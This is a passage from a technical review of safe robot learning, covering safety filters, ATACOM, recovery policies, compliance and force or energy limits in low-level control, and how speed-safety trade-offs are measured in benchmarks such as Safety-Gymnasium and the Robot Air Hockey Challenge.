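The moving mass is 0.93 kg, so the filter scales down any command above 0.80 m/s and keeps its direction. With the stiffness and mass that ISO/TS 15066 lists for a hand, the impact formula gives a force of about 133 N at 0.80 m/s, even if the hand can recoil. This contradicts Mulkana and colleagues' claim that the filter guarantees a force below 50 N. Staying under 50 N would require limiting the speed to 0.30 m/s, or the energy to about 0.04 J.

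The measured forces were nevertheless low. Twelve people held out five small objects in two positions, three times each. The force stayed below 10 N in all 360 handovers and below 7 N in 95% of them. This is probably due more to the policy's gentle approach than to the barrier, but there was no real-world test without the barrier to confirm it.

Only half of 30 separate reaching trials ended within 1 cm of the target, and some participants moved their hands slightly to help the robot during the handovers. Mulkana and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the barrier, which they say suppressed small corrections near the target. But a cap of 0.80 m/s should rarely affect small corrections, so differences between simulation and reality seem a likelier cause. A person can compensate for a centimetre of error in a handover, but inserting a USB plug requires greater accuracy.

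### ATACOM, where every action is allowed

A filter corrects a forbidden action after the policy proposes it, whereas ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) redefines the actions so that every action the policy can propose is allowed. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by ATACOM's developers, compares this to moving on a sphere, where a point stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to the surface.

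The method turns each limit into such a surface by adding a *slack variable*, the room left before the limit. In the wall example, the slack is the distance to the wall, and the hand's position and the slack must add up to a fixed total. The policy chooses a direction along that surface. As the hand approaches the wall, the same policy output moves it less and less, and at the wall it doesn't move the hand at all. The calculation needs only matrix operations, and any RL algorithm can explore at random with this method.

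*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) used ATACOM to let a real KUKA arm practise air hockey, a fast game in which the arm must not hit the table. A policy that scored in 87% of simulated attempts scored in only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 practice shots, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%, and the largest constraint violation during the evaluations was close to zero. Its shots were no faster than before the practice, with a puck speed of 0.97 m/s. A conventional planner shot the puck at 1.23 m/s but scored only 30% of the time.

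ATACOM's safety depends on an accurate model of the arm. When Liu and colleagues gave it too high a figure for the arm's top speed in simulation, the puck moved faster and the success rate rose, but the arm broke its limits more often because it could not carry out the commands. With the correct figure, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, mainly because the controller ran only 50 times a second and tracked its commands imperfectly.

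ATACOM also needs information about how obstacles move. Liu and colleagues had a simulated robot cross a space with ten obstacles moving at the robot's top speed. The robot succeeded 90% of the time when it had the obstacles' exact velocities and 34% when it treated them as stationary. Even with exact velocities, it sometimes failed because several obstacles could close in and leave it no safe move. The Robohub article gives the example of prey that avoids each predator individually until the group traps it.

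*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects another flaw in the original method. Near a limit, the original method shrinks movements away from the limit as well as towards it, so a robot that gets close tends to stay there. The new version shrinks only the movements towards the limit. Across simulated air hockey and drone tasks, policies learned faster, with similar or fewer violations except early in training. In the full air hockey task, faster motion could also cause small violations because the model left out the arm's torques.

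### Handing over to a recovery policy

Barrier functions and ATACOM need a formula for the limit and a model of the robot. Where neither is available, a system can learn to estimate risk and hand control to a second policy when the risk gets too high. *Recovery RL* (2020) did this with a *safety critic*, a network that predicts future violations, and a *recovery policy*, trained to bring the robot back to low-risk states.

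*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a related design that Google used on a real four-legged robot. Engineers defined a set of postures from which the robot could still save itself, rather than relying on a learned critic. The recovery policy took over when the robot entered that set, and the system used an approximate model of the robot to determine when it was safe to switch back. The robot learned an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. On the energy-saving gait, the recovery policy's share of control dropped from 20% to almost zero. Balancing on two legs was harder. The robot fell four times, and the recovery policy was still active 67.5% of the time at the end.

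*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applies a safety critic to manipulation tasks, including inserting a real USB plug. The risk at each step is 1 if the robot violates a limit, such as a force limit. Otherwise, it is the expected risk at the next step multiplied by a discount factor. If that factor were 0.9, a violation certain to happen in ten steps would give a risk of 0.35, rising to 0.81 when the violation was two steps away. A threshold of 0.5 would then trigger the recovery policy six steps before the violation.

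A critic can make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations missing from its training data. SEVI's critic therefore also estimates how much evidence supports each prediction, and the recovery policy takes over if the risk or the uncertainty is too high. Earlier methods estimate uncertainty by comparing several networks or repeated runs of one network, which takes longer than SEVI's single pass.

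SEVI's recovery policy learns beforehand from people steering the robot out of near-failures, because learning recovery by trial and error would mean exploring where damage is likely. Across two simulated tasks and the USB task, SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than an earlier recovery method, and the highest final success rate of the methods tested. Shithil and Liu do not guarantee zero violations. The recovery policy also learns to reduce the risk estimated by the critic, so errors in that estimate can mislead the policy, although staying close to the human examples limits the harm.

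Training a recovery policy can take millions of steps. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports between 3 and 10 million in simulation, depending on the robot. At 50 steps a second, 10 million steps would take 56 hours on a real machine. One of its three recovery policies still did not recover reliably. Designers choose the starting states for this training, and a policy that is still learning may get the robot into worse ones. SRL-VIC and Bresa, which the next section covers, combine safety critics with control of the arm's stiffness in contact tasks.

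### Filtering an imitated policy

When a barrier filter pushes aside a robot trained by imitation, the robot ends up in a state that no demonstration contains, and the policy's next action may make no sense. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three simulated robomimic tasks with a ball moving across the table. The policy succeeded in 91% of attempts without a filter and 4% with a barrier filter.

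Their own filter only brakes the robot along the policy's path, so it works like retiming for safety. A thousand times a second, it checks that the robot could still stop before the ball reaches it, given the ball's maximum speed and the measurement error. The policy receives images and joint angles but no velocities, so its inputs still resemble its training data when the robot slows or stops. Success averaged 69% when the robot had to be at rest before any possible contact, and 72% when it was allowed to touch the ball at low energy. However, success at placing the square nut fell from 74% to 38%.

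In *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026), a policy has an *execution guarantee* in a region of states if it achieves its own best success rate when it starts there. If that rate is 70%, a policy with the guarantee can still fail in 30% of attempts. The guarantee also does not cover force.

Ahmed and colleagues define the region by what the robot's camera can see. They build a 3D model of the scene from the demonstration images and render the view from thousands of nearby gripper positions. A position scores well if the target is near the centre of the view and the policy's image network produces features similar to those from the demonstrations. Further checks exclude positions that are too close to the table or tilted too far. While the robot runs, a recovery controller makes the smallest change to each action that keeps the gripper in the region. The constraint as printed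 limits how fast the score may rise instead of how fast it may fall, presumably because of a sign error.

In a real candy-sorting task, the controller raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 70% to 85% in the largest set of attempts. With new starting positions, disturbances and unfamiliar objects, it raised the rate from 45% to 83%. However, one reported rate, 59%, is impossible with any of the stated real-world sample sizes of 20, 30 and 50. The controller also beat what was supposed to be the policy's best success rate, so that rate is a measured baseline and not a true maximum.

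The argument assumes that no new obstacle hides the target and that the robot can follow any clear straight path to it. It also does not cover whether a grasp will hold. Keeping the target in view makes the policy more reliable, but the gripper can still crush the object.

### Choosing actions that leave a way to finish

A filter that checks only the next action can approve a *safe dead end*, a harmless move after which the policy can no longer finish safely. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen and colleagues propose *feasible-future decoding*, which also considers what happens afterwards. Leaving aside other rewards and costs, the ideal score for an action is

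probability that the policy picks it × probability that the policy then finishes safely

Suppose a VLA gives one action a probability of 0.6, but only 20% of attempts would finish safely after it. A second action has a probability of 0.3 and a 70% chance of a safe finish. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of a safe finish gives 0.12 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so the second is chosen. An action that cannot lead to a safe finish scores zero, however likely the policy is to choose it.

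Nobody can calculate the second probability while a robot is running, so the practical version uses a rough score based on recent failures, collisions, and the target's visibility and distance. It compares 12 candidate actions, mainly when the policy is about to repeat an action that just failed or caused a collision. It therefore misses dead ends that don't trigger this comparison.

Nguyen and colleagues tested six combinations of task and policy in SafeVLA's simulated homes. The table gives the success rate and average safety cost per attempt for three of them.

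| Task and policy | Original policy | Checks the next actions only | Feasible-future decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object, ordinary policy | 78%, 8.0 | 68%, 0.9 | 76%, 3.4 |
| Fetch it, ordinary policy | 49%, 15.1 | 31%, 3.0 | 51%, 10.8 |
| Fetch it, safety-trained policy | 57%, 3.5 | 37%, 1.7 | 56%, 3.0 |

Checking only the next actions always gave the lowest cost, partly because attempts ended sooner and failed more often. Feasible-future decoding kept most of the success but reduced the cost less. The robot still incurred a cost of 10.8 per fetch, so it was not safe.

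The term for future prospects contributed less than the method's name suggests. With this term switched off, the rest of the method still avoided repeating recent failures. Switching it on lowered the average cost in four of the six settings, but in one it raised the cost and reduced success by 3 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also simulated the future directly, once per attempt, with four continuations for each of up to three actions. The number of fetching attempts that finished without any safety cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172 (27.9% to 30.2%).

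All of these tests used a simulator that reported every safety cost to the method. A real robot would have to detect its own collisions, and any light or brief contacts its detector missed would not trigger the check.

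## Compliance and force limits in the low-level controller

Besides using a safety filter to restrict which movements a robot may make, engineers can limit how hard the arm pushes during a movement. They set this limit in the low-level controller, the program that turns a policy's target positions into motor torques, often 500 or 1,000 times a second. The limit applies whatever the policy outputs, but if it is too low, it can stop the robot from finishing its task.

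### A virtual spring

The usual method is *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the commanded position:

F = K(x_cmd − x) + D(v_cmd − v)

Here x_cmd and v_cmd are the commanded position and speed, and x and v are the actual ones. K is the stiffness, and D is the damping, which keeps the arm from bouncing. An error of 1 cm produces a push of 20 N when K = 2,000 N/m, but only 2 N when K = 200 N/m.

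The softer setting makes the arm less precise and slower. The table shows both settings for an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg and just enough damping to prevent overshoot. Its values are for a v_cmd of zero, as in *FORGE*'s controller, so the damper resists all movement.

| | K = 2,000 N/m | K = 200 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Push from a 1 cm error | 20 N | 2 N |
| Position error that 2 N of friction can cause | 1 mm | 10 mm |
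| Lag behind a target moving at 0.25 m/s | 16 mm | 50 mm |
| Push 0.1 s after a wall stops the arm, if the target keeps moving | 82 N | 15 N |

An error of 10 mm is far too large for inserting a plug, and the soft arm has to move at about a third of the stiff arm's speed to follow its target as closely. The soft arm presses much less hard after an unexpected contact, but softness does little to reduce the first spike in force during a collision.

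*FORGE* reports a small test of this trade-off on a real arm, using policies trained without a force penalty at stiffness settings of 400 and 600, with 45 trials per task at each. The lower setting cut the average peak force from 16.6 to 11.9 N for the peg and from 15.7 to 11.0 N for the gear. Successful attempts took 0.3 seconds longer for the peg and 0.5 seconds longer for the gear, which is small compared with the variation between trials. The success rate fell for the peg and rose for the gear.

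Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHaRe-RL* that an arm with low stiffness can still press very hard if the policy commands a distant position. At a stiffness of 200 N/m, a target 30 cm behind a surface produces 60 N. Many controllers therefore also limit how far the target may be from the arm. If that distance is at most λ and the stiffness is K, the spring force is at most λK. During training, *FORGE* varied λ and K so that this maximum lay between 6.4 and 20 N.

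### Stiffness as part of the action

A task may need a stiff arm at one moment and a soft one at the next, so some policies output a stiffness along with each movement. In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulated maze. A Franka arm had to move a peg 3 cm wide through a channel 5 cm wide, guided by touch alone, with three heavy balls in the way. At each step, the policy chose a movement of up to 3 cm along each of two axes and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m. A recovery policy took over when a safety critic predicted too much force.

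They compared the full method with three reduced versions:

- With the stiffness fixed at 300 N/m, the arm broke the force limit least often but got stuck at the balls. The spring formula explains why, because a 3 cm movement at that stiffness pushes with only 9 N.
- With the stiffness fixed at 1,000 N/m, the same movement pushes with 30 N. The arm broke the limit more often than the full method and succeeded less often.
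- With variable stiffness but no recovery policy, the arm came second overall.

Variable stiffness therefore seems to have mattered more than recovery, though each version had only three training runs. The full method learned to stay stiff in the direction of travel and soft sideways, so that the walls could guide the peg. In 100 simulated tests, it always reached the exit without exceeding the limit. It was slightly slower than the versions with high stiffness or no recovery policy, and faster than the soft one. On a real arm, it succeeded in 4 of 5 trials, and in 6 of 6 after retraining with noisy sensor readings.

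In that design, the critic checks an action only before it begins, and force can build up while the arm carries it out. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) moved the check into the fast control loop, where it can interrupt a movement. They set a force limit of 30 N and trained each method 12 times, with 500 attempts per run. *Bresa* averaged 82 successes and 166 violations of the limit per run, while the earlier design averaged 11 successes and 271 violations.

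*Bresa*'s runs varied widely around the average. The best three averaged 236 successes, so the other nine averaged only about 30. The best policy succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated tests, with 2 violations, and after more training it succeeded in all 10 tests on a real arm. But a third of the training attempts had exceeded 30 N, so the method is suited to training in simulation, not on real connectors.

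An imitation policy can learn stiffness only if the demonstrations contain it, and most do not. A push of 10 N could come from a soft spring of 200 N/m compressed by 5 cm or a stiff one of 2,000 N/m compressed by 5 mm. *Compliance for Free* (Guda, Colomé and Torras, 2026) resolves this with a leader arm that passes the contact force back to the operator. The leader's position shows where the operator was aiming, and the follower's joint torques give the force, so a regression over 0.3-second windows can estimate the stiffness.

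They used these estimates to train a VLA that outputs stiffness with each target position, then compared it with four alternatives on a whiteboard-wiping task, running 24 trials per policy.

| Policy | Success | Average peak force | Trials above 40 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness fixed by hand at 300 N/m | 33% | 34.9 N | 6 |
| Stiffness fixed at the demonstrations' typical level | 0% | 21.4 N | 0 |
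| Receives force readings, outputs positions only | 42% | 32.3 N | 2 |
| Predicts stiffness separately from position | 21% | 19.6 N | 0 |
| Predicts stiffness and position together | 50% | 26.3 N | 1 |

The policy with no successes was too soft in rotation to hold the eraser flat against the board. The policy that predicted stiffness and position together had the highest success rate, but it succeeded in only two more trials than the policy with force readings. Its advantage was clearer when the instruction changed from wiping "normally" to wiping "firmly", which raised its typical force from 6.4 to 9.1 N but did not significantly change the force of any other policy.

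### Limiting energy

Changing the stiffness during contact can add energy to the arm. A virtual spring stretched by 3 cm stores 0.14 joules at 300 N/m and 0.45 joules at 1,000 N/m. If an obstacle gives way just after the stiffness rises, an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg can reach 0.67 m/s instead of 0.37 m/s. Repeated changes at the wrong moments can also make the arm vibrate.

A *passive* controller avoids this because it never gives out more energy than it has taken in, apart from a fixed initial store. Engineers often enforce this with an *energy tank*, a running total of available energy kept in software. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) added one to the maze task in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*. The controller subtracts the energy that the virtual spring puts into motion from the tank, and blocks further increases in stiffness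 once the tank is empty. It also limits power, which is force times speed, by scaling down the motor torques when the spring would deliver too much.

The deployed controller had an energy budget of 6 joules and a power limit of 0.5 watts. At that power, the arm can push with 10 N at 5 cm/s. Six joules is enough to push with that force for 60 cm, slightly less than the length of the maze.

Tight energy limits made training harder. Policies trained with a budget of 8 joules succeeded in 99% of tests, but adding a power limit of 0.7 watts reduced this to 62%, with large differences between training runs. Policies trained without energy limits always reached the exit when nothing restricted their energy, but they consistently broke a 0.5-watt power limit when the researchers monitored it.

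With the energy-limiting controller on, both the ordinary policies and those trained with only a budget succeeded in nearly every simulated test. At least in this maze, then, a policy can work under an external energy limit that it was not trained with. Training with a budget mainly saved energy. Most runs took about 30 seconds, and the more cautious policies took slightly longer on average.

A controller with an energy limit still needs a force limit. An arm that presses on a wall without moving does no work, so it can press with 100 N without using any of its allowed energy. The study therefore kept a separate force limit of 40 N.

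### Limits that tighten on contact

A low force limit slows the arm in free space, where it needs force to accelerate and overcome friction. *SHaRe-RL* therefore allows up to 30 N along each axis until the arm touches something, then lowers the limit as the measured force F rises:

F_limit = F_max · (a + (1 − a)e^(−F/θ))

The constant a sets a floor, and θ controls how quickly the limit falls. With F_max = 30 N, a = 0.15 and θ = 1.27 N, for example, the limits are:

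| Measured force | Force limit |
|---|---|
| 0 N | 30 N |
| 1 N | 16.1 N |
| 2 N | 9.8 N |
| 5 N | 5.0 N |
| 10 N | 4.5 N |

If the arm keeps pushing as hard as the limit allows, the force settles at 5 N, where the measured force and the limit are equal. Without the floor, a curve that also passes through 5 N would be so steep that a measured force 1 N too high would lower the limit by 1.5 N. Each correction would then be larger than the error, and the force would swing up and down instead of settling.

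Stranghöner and colleagues tested the limit by commanding a real arm to push with 20 N against a rigid stop. In 20 trials, the force took 0.3 seconds on average to settle within 1 N of the 5 N target. This shows good control of sustained pressing but is weaker evidence about impacts, since the example collision in the first section peaks after 10 milliseconds. Their proof that the force stays bounded also leaves out the arm's momentum, because it assumes that the contact force equals the commanded force.

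The adaptive limit also saved time when people operated the arm to insert an industrial connector with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. They always succeeded with it and took 4.5 seconds on average. With a limit that stayed equally tight in free space, they succeeded 90% of the time and took 5.2 seconds, and all the failures were timeouts. After three hours of RL with the adaptive limit, the robot succeeded in 20 of 20 trials and took 3.5 seconds. Scripted stages and human corrections contributed to that result, so it does not show how much the limit itself helped.

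### Giving the policy a force limit

The policy in *FORGE* learns from a penalty to respect a given force limit, and it receives force readings as input. The readings let it compensate for the controller's stiffness by commanding smaller movements when the arm is stiffer. In a peg test, its average force stayed low at all five stiffness settings, while a version without force readings often exceeded the 7.5 N limit at the stiffer ones.

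Gentler contact also saved time in the nut task. *FORGE* succeeded in 69% of trials, took 11.4 seconds and had an average peak force of 14.5 N. IndustReal, an earlier method without force readings, succeeded in 36%, took 22.3 seconds and peaked at 22.3 N.

*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) extends this approach to a policy that also chooses its stiffness and speed of advance. In simulation, the robot pushes a peg 3 cm into a hole tilted by 17 degrees. The force limit varies between 6.5 and 9 N during training. The controller separately keeps the stiffness within a permitted range that the policy does not receive as an input.

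He and Deng count an attempt as a success only if the force along the hole never exceeds the limit. The policy succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with 50% for a controller with a fixed stiffness and no learned corrections. The results depended strongly on the limit:

- At 5.5 N, below the training range, no attempt succeeded, although most still inserted the peg.
- At 6.5 N, 37% succeeded. For a policy trained without the limit as an input, the figure was 3%.
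- Between 9.25 and 10 N, above the training range, more than 98% succeeded.

Average completion time also fell as the force limit rose, but mainly because fewer attempts failed, and He and Deng count every failure as the full 25 seconds. Among attempts that inserted the peg, the time hardly changed.

When He and Deng replaced the policy's stiffness request with a constant, the results did not change significantly. However, the policy could vary the stiffness by only about 10% either side of that constant, so there was little to gain from adjusting it.

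### Limits that loosen as the robot improves

A new policy is most likely to make mistakes, so it could start with a low limit and gain strength as it improves. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, did this with the torque at each joint:

T_limit = D_safe / p

Held and colleagues set the torque limit to D_safe / p, where D_safe is the expected damage they accept and p is the predicted share of time steps in which the robot breaks a safety rule. To get p, they take the share measured in recent attempts and add an allowance for how much the next changes to the policy and the limit could raise it. With D_safe = 0.5, the limit is 1 newton-metre if p is 50% and 2.5 newton-metres if p is 20%. If the robot starts breaking the rules more often, the limit falls again. The formula assumes that damage is proportional to torque, which they did not test.

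The task was to swirl a cup without tilting it too far. In simulation, the torque limit started at 0.1 newton-metres and could rise by at most 5% per update, up to 3 newton-metres. Reaching that maximum takes at least 70 updates, which is nearly an hour of motion with five ten-second attempts between updates.

The real robot had too much friction to start that gently, so Held and colleagues began at 1.8 newton-metres, with D_safe set to 1.3. These numbers keep the expected damage within the budget only if the robot breaks the rule less than 72% of the time at the start. The rate was below 72% in all three runs. In a separate test with a cup full of almonds, the robot spilled 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes with torque limits and 18.2 without them. Held and colleagues expected low torque to slow the robot, but they measured spilling, not speed.

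### Where these limits fail

If something pushes the hand another millimetre, a virtual spring of 200 N/m adds 0.2 N, while the rigid arm in the first section's example adds 50 N. A soft arm can no longer yield at the end of a joint's range, and its structure takes the load, which is why KinetIQ Ascend has a force-triggered stop. Nguyen and colleagues penalise their policy for reaching joint limits, which makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out. A push along the length of a straight arm causes a similar problem because it produces almost no torque at the joints, so a controller that estimates force from joint torques may miss it.

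Some tasks also need more force than a cautious limit allows. Nguyen and colleagues' robot lifted a 1 kg box with a limit of 2 N per palm, but only because the box had latches that rested on the robot's hands. Holding the box by friction instead would take about 10 N per palm, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5.

If nobody knows how much force a task needs, the robot can search for it. *FORGE* started with a force limit of 7.5 N on a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N, and raised the limit by 5 N after each attempt that the policy judged unsuccessful. The buckle closed in all 10 trials, nine times on the third attempt. In two trials the policy failed to recognise its success, so the robot would have pressed harder on a buckle that was already closed. The search is also dangerous for fragile parts, as Rah and Oh's broken gears showed.

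In He and Deng's experiment, the controller kept the stiffness within its permitted range at every step, whatever the policy requested. The policy had only learned to respect the force limit, and in about one attempt in nine it inserted the peg but exceeded the limit. When the limit was 5.5 N, it did so in most attempts. A controller that enforced 5.5 N would probably have left many of those pegs partly inserted.

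An unfinished insertion is usually better than a broken part, because the robot or an operator can notice it and try again, whereas a cracked housing may pass as a success. A force limit can make the task impossible, but choosing the right value mostly avoids this. The limit should be above the force the task needs, which data sheets often list for connectors, and below the force that breaks the part. If a connector needs 15 N and its pins survive 40 N, a limit of 25 N leaves a margin on both sides. If the part breaks at less force than the insertion needs, a learned limit cannot help either, and the engineers have to change the part, the gripper or the alignment method.

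## How the trade-off is measured

Success rate and task time can leave out a lot of harm. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) tested GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, on opening a simulated microwave door. The robot opened the door in 92% of attempts, but it did so without damaging anything in only 4% of attempts.

### What each measure misses

Researchers have several other ways to detect harm, and each has a blind spot.

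| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | The hardest moment of an attempt | How long the force lasted, and peaks between sensor readings |
| Time above a limit | Sustained overload | Short impacts |
| Impulse (force multiplied by time) | The total push | Whether it was a blow or a gentle press |
| Number of violations | How often the robot broke a limit | By how much |
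| Interventions | How often a person or a force stop stepped in | Harm that came too fast or went unnoticed |
| Wear | Slow damage to gears and contacts | Which policy caused it, if several share a robot |

These measures can give very different results for the same event. The example collision from the first section, with its 79 N peak, has an impulse of only 1 newton-second if the hand bounces back. A gentle press of 10 N for five seconds has an impulse of 50 newton-seconds, so by this measure it is 50 times worse. The collision stays above 60 N for only 9 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of a ten-second attempt. If the software averages force over 20-millisecond steps, it records at most 50 N and registers no violation of a 60 N limit.

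*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long safety violations last when vision-language-action (VLA) models attempt tasks in simulation. In attempts that exceeded a force limit, the longest continuous stretch above it had a median of one control step in tabletop tasks and four in kitchen tasks. Tilting a held object too far or displacing a nearby one typically lasted dozens of steps. Time above a limit is therefore a reasonable measure for spills and displaced objects but a poor one for impacts.

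To record how far an attempt went past a limit, Fan and colleagues also calculate a severity between 0 and 1:

severity = min(1, (force − limit) / (severe level − limit))

With a limit of 200 N and a severe level of 400 N, a force of 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5 and 500 N scores 1. An attempt's score is based on its worst violation of any limit. Because scores are capped at 1, 8,000 N scores the same as 400 N, so peak force is still worth reporting. Publishing several measures of the same attempts also makes errors easier to find, such as the contradictions in PAC-ACT's force table.

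### Counting failures and repairs

Many papers average task time over successful attempts only, which makes a risky policy look better than it is. Suppose a risky policy inserts a plug in 5 seconds but succeeds only half the time, while a careful policy takes 10 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. With either policy, a failed attempt runs until a 20-second timeout. The risky policy is twice as fast when only successes are counted, but it averages one failure per success, so each inserted plug takes 25 seconds of robot time, compared with about 11 for the careful policy.

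The successful attempts may also be the easy ones. If the hasty policy fails whenever the socket is slightly out of place, its average time over successful attempts covers only well-placed sockets. Measuring force only in successful attempts would likewise miss much of the danger. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, 58% of failed attempts broke at least one safety limit, compared with 22% of successful ones.

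Throughput accounts for failures, but it can leave out repair time. Suppose policy A makes 400 picks an hour with a breakdown every 1,000 picks, while policy B makes 300 an hour with a breakdown every 10,000. If each breakdown stops the robot for two hours, A averages about 222 picks an hour including repair time, and B about 283.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks per breakdown | 1,000 | 10,000 |
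| Working time | 2.5 hours | 33.3 hours |
| Repair time | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Picks per hour, counting repairs | 222 | 283 |

The slower policy gets more done. Policy A, the faster one, would get more done if repairs took less than about 56 minutes, or if it broke down less often than about once every 1,940 picks. A short test would probably give the wrong answer, because policy A has a 67% chance of getting through its first hour without a breakdown, and its measured rate would then be 400 picks an hour.

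The calculation includes only lost time. A factory can add the cost of broken parts by converting it into hours of production, but there is no sensible way to convert a worker's injury into hours, so injuries need a separate limit.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a policy causes damage with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without damage is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no damage occurs in n trials, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n.

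| Clean trials | Highest damage rate still plausible | Time at 300 trials an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 1 hour |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 hours |

Even if none of RoboPace's 50 trials had caused damage, they would have ruled out only damage rates above about 6%. With one broken part, they rule out only rates above about 9%.

Showing that a policy breaks down on fewer than one in 10,000 picks takes about 30,000 picks in a row without a breakdown. A policy that breaks down at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, so a policy has to be considerably better than the limit to pass reliably.

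Fifty insertions into the same connector are not independent trials, because each one may weaken the pins for the next. Fifty trials in one laboratory are also weak evidence of how a policy will perform in a factory with different lighting and worn sockets. Measuring the peak force in each trial provides more information than recording only whether something broke. If a part breaks at 40 N, a policy whose highest peak in 50 trials was 10 N is probably safer than one whose highest was 38 N, although neither broke anything. Estimating a damage rate from these peaks still requires an assumption about how often much larger ones occur.

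### Comparing policies at more than one speed

Because faster policies can be less safe, a fair comparison requires finding the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no alternative beats on speed or safety without doing worse on the other.

Comparing two methods at their default settings can suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. Suppose method X takes 10 seconds with a peak force of 40 N, and method Y takes 6 seconds with a peak of 60 N, so neither is better on both measures. If an engineer slows Y down evenly until it takes 10 seconds, its peak force by the impact formula is 36 N. Y is then gentler than X at the same speed, so X is not on the Pareto front. The formula leaves out the force from the motors, so the engineer would still have to test Y at the lower speed.

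Testing at only one speed can also hide a difference in success rates. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, a scripted expert and a policy trained on its demonstrations both put a parcel into a container every time at normal speed. At the highest demonstrated speed, the expert succeeded in 84% of attempts and the policy in 53%. Between those speeds, the success rates of two policies with different random starting parameters fell by 34 and 48 percentage points, so evaluating a method also requires several training runs.

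A combined score is convenient for choosing among hundreds of training settings, but Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on it for final results. A low score could mean that the robot failed, moved too cautiously or pressed too hard. They recommend reporting how many attempts succeeded, how many broke a limit and how many succeeded without breaking one.

### Reward and cost in safe-RL benchmarks

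Benchmarks for safe RL measure task reward and safety cost separately. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) provides simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, pushes a box or presses buttons. The robot incurs a cost for touching a pillar, entering a hazardous area, or touching or displacing a fragile vase. In the velocity tasks, moving faster earns more reward, but speed also incurs the cost, so the policy has to balance the two directly. The other costs mostly record contact and position, so they are weak evidence of how hard a robot hits things.

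*GUARD* (2023) compares safe-RL algorithms with TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. It divides each method's reward and cost by TRPO's and caps the reward ratio at 1. If TRPO earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 50, a method with a reward of 15 and a cost of 10 scores 0.75 for reward and 0.2 for cost. These ratios put tasks with different scales on one chart, but they don't show whether a cost of 10 is acceptable. *GUARD* also compares the *cost rate*, the average cost over all of training, which matters if the robot learns on real hardware.

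All the safe methods had a target cost of zero, and the constrained ones had trouble reaching it. When results were averaged by type of method, those with a Lagrange multiplier were the safest but gave up much of the reward on complex robots. Constrained Policy Optimization and a variant kept their reward close to TRPO's but became less safe as the robots grew more complex. Methods that correct each action worked well only on simple robots. Individual comparisons could differ from these averages. On simulated arms, for instance, the multiplier methods had trouble earning reward, while the action-correcting ones did well on both reward and safety.

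### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, scored safety alongside play. Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, describe how teams submitted controllers for a simulated KUKA arm that had to score goals, defend, and move the puck into a good position. Each episode in which the robot broke a rule added penalty points:

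- 3 points if the mallet left the table area or the correct height;
- 2 points for exceeding a joint's range;
- 1 point for exceeding a joint's speed limit;
- 0.5 to 2 points for computing too slowly.

The organisers classed entries with up to 500 points as "deployable" and those with more than 500 and up to 1,500 as "improvable". They ranked entries by success, but only within each class. This table shows six of the 13 qualifying entries.

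| Entry | Success score | Penalty points | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 73.8 | 327.5 | Deployable |
| Air-HocKIT | 66.2 | 341 | Deployable |
| SpaceR | 34.4 | 221 | Deployable |
| ATACOM baseline | 27.8 | 33 | Deployable |
| Kalash Jain | 9.5 | 0 | Deployable |
| RL3_polimi | 41.0 | 920 | Improvable |

RL3_polimi had the third-highest success score but ranked below all eight deployable entries, including Kalash Jain, which never scored a goal in the hitting task. The Pareto front for success score and penalty points consists of AiRLIHockey, SpaceR, the ATACOM baseline and Kalash Jain. Air-HocKIT is not on the front because AiRLIHockey had both a higher success score and fewer penalty points. A robot that barely moves can reach the front by breaking no rules, so a policy on the front isn't necessarily useful.

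The class boundaries were loose enough that a robot could leave the permitted area in 166 episodes and still count as deployable if it broke no other rule. The points also did not reflect how far or for how long the robot exceeded a limit, and no rule covered contact force.

AiRLIHockey, which relied heavily on classical planning and control, also won the simulated tournament with 33 points, ahead of SpaceR with 21 and Air-HocKIT with 20. Air-HocKIT lost many games in the first round because a faulty policy incurred too many penalty points. Teams that exceeded the limits also risked disqualification, according to *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

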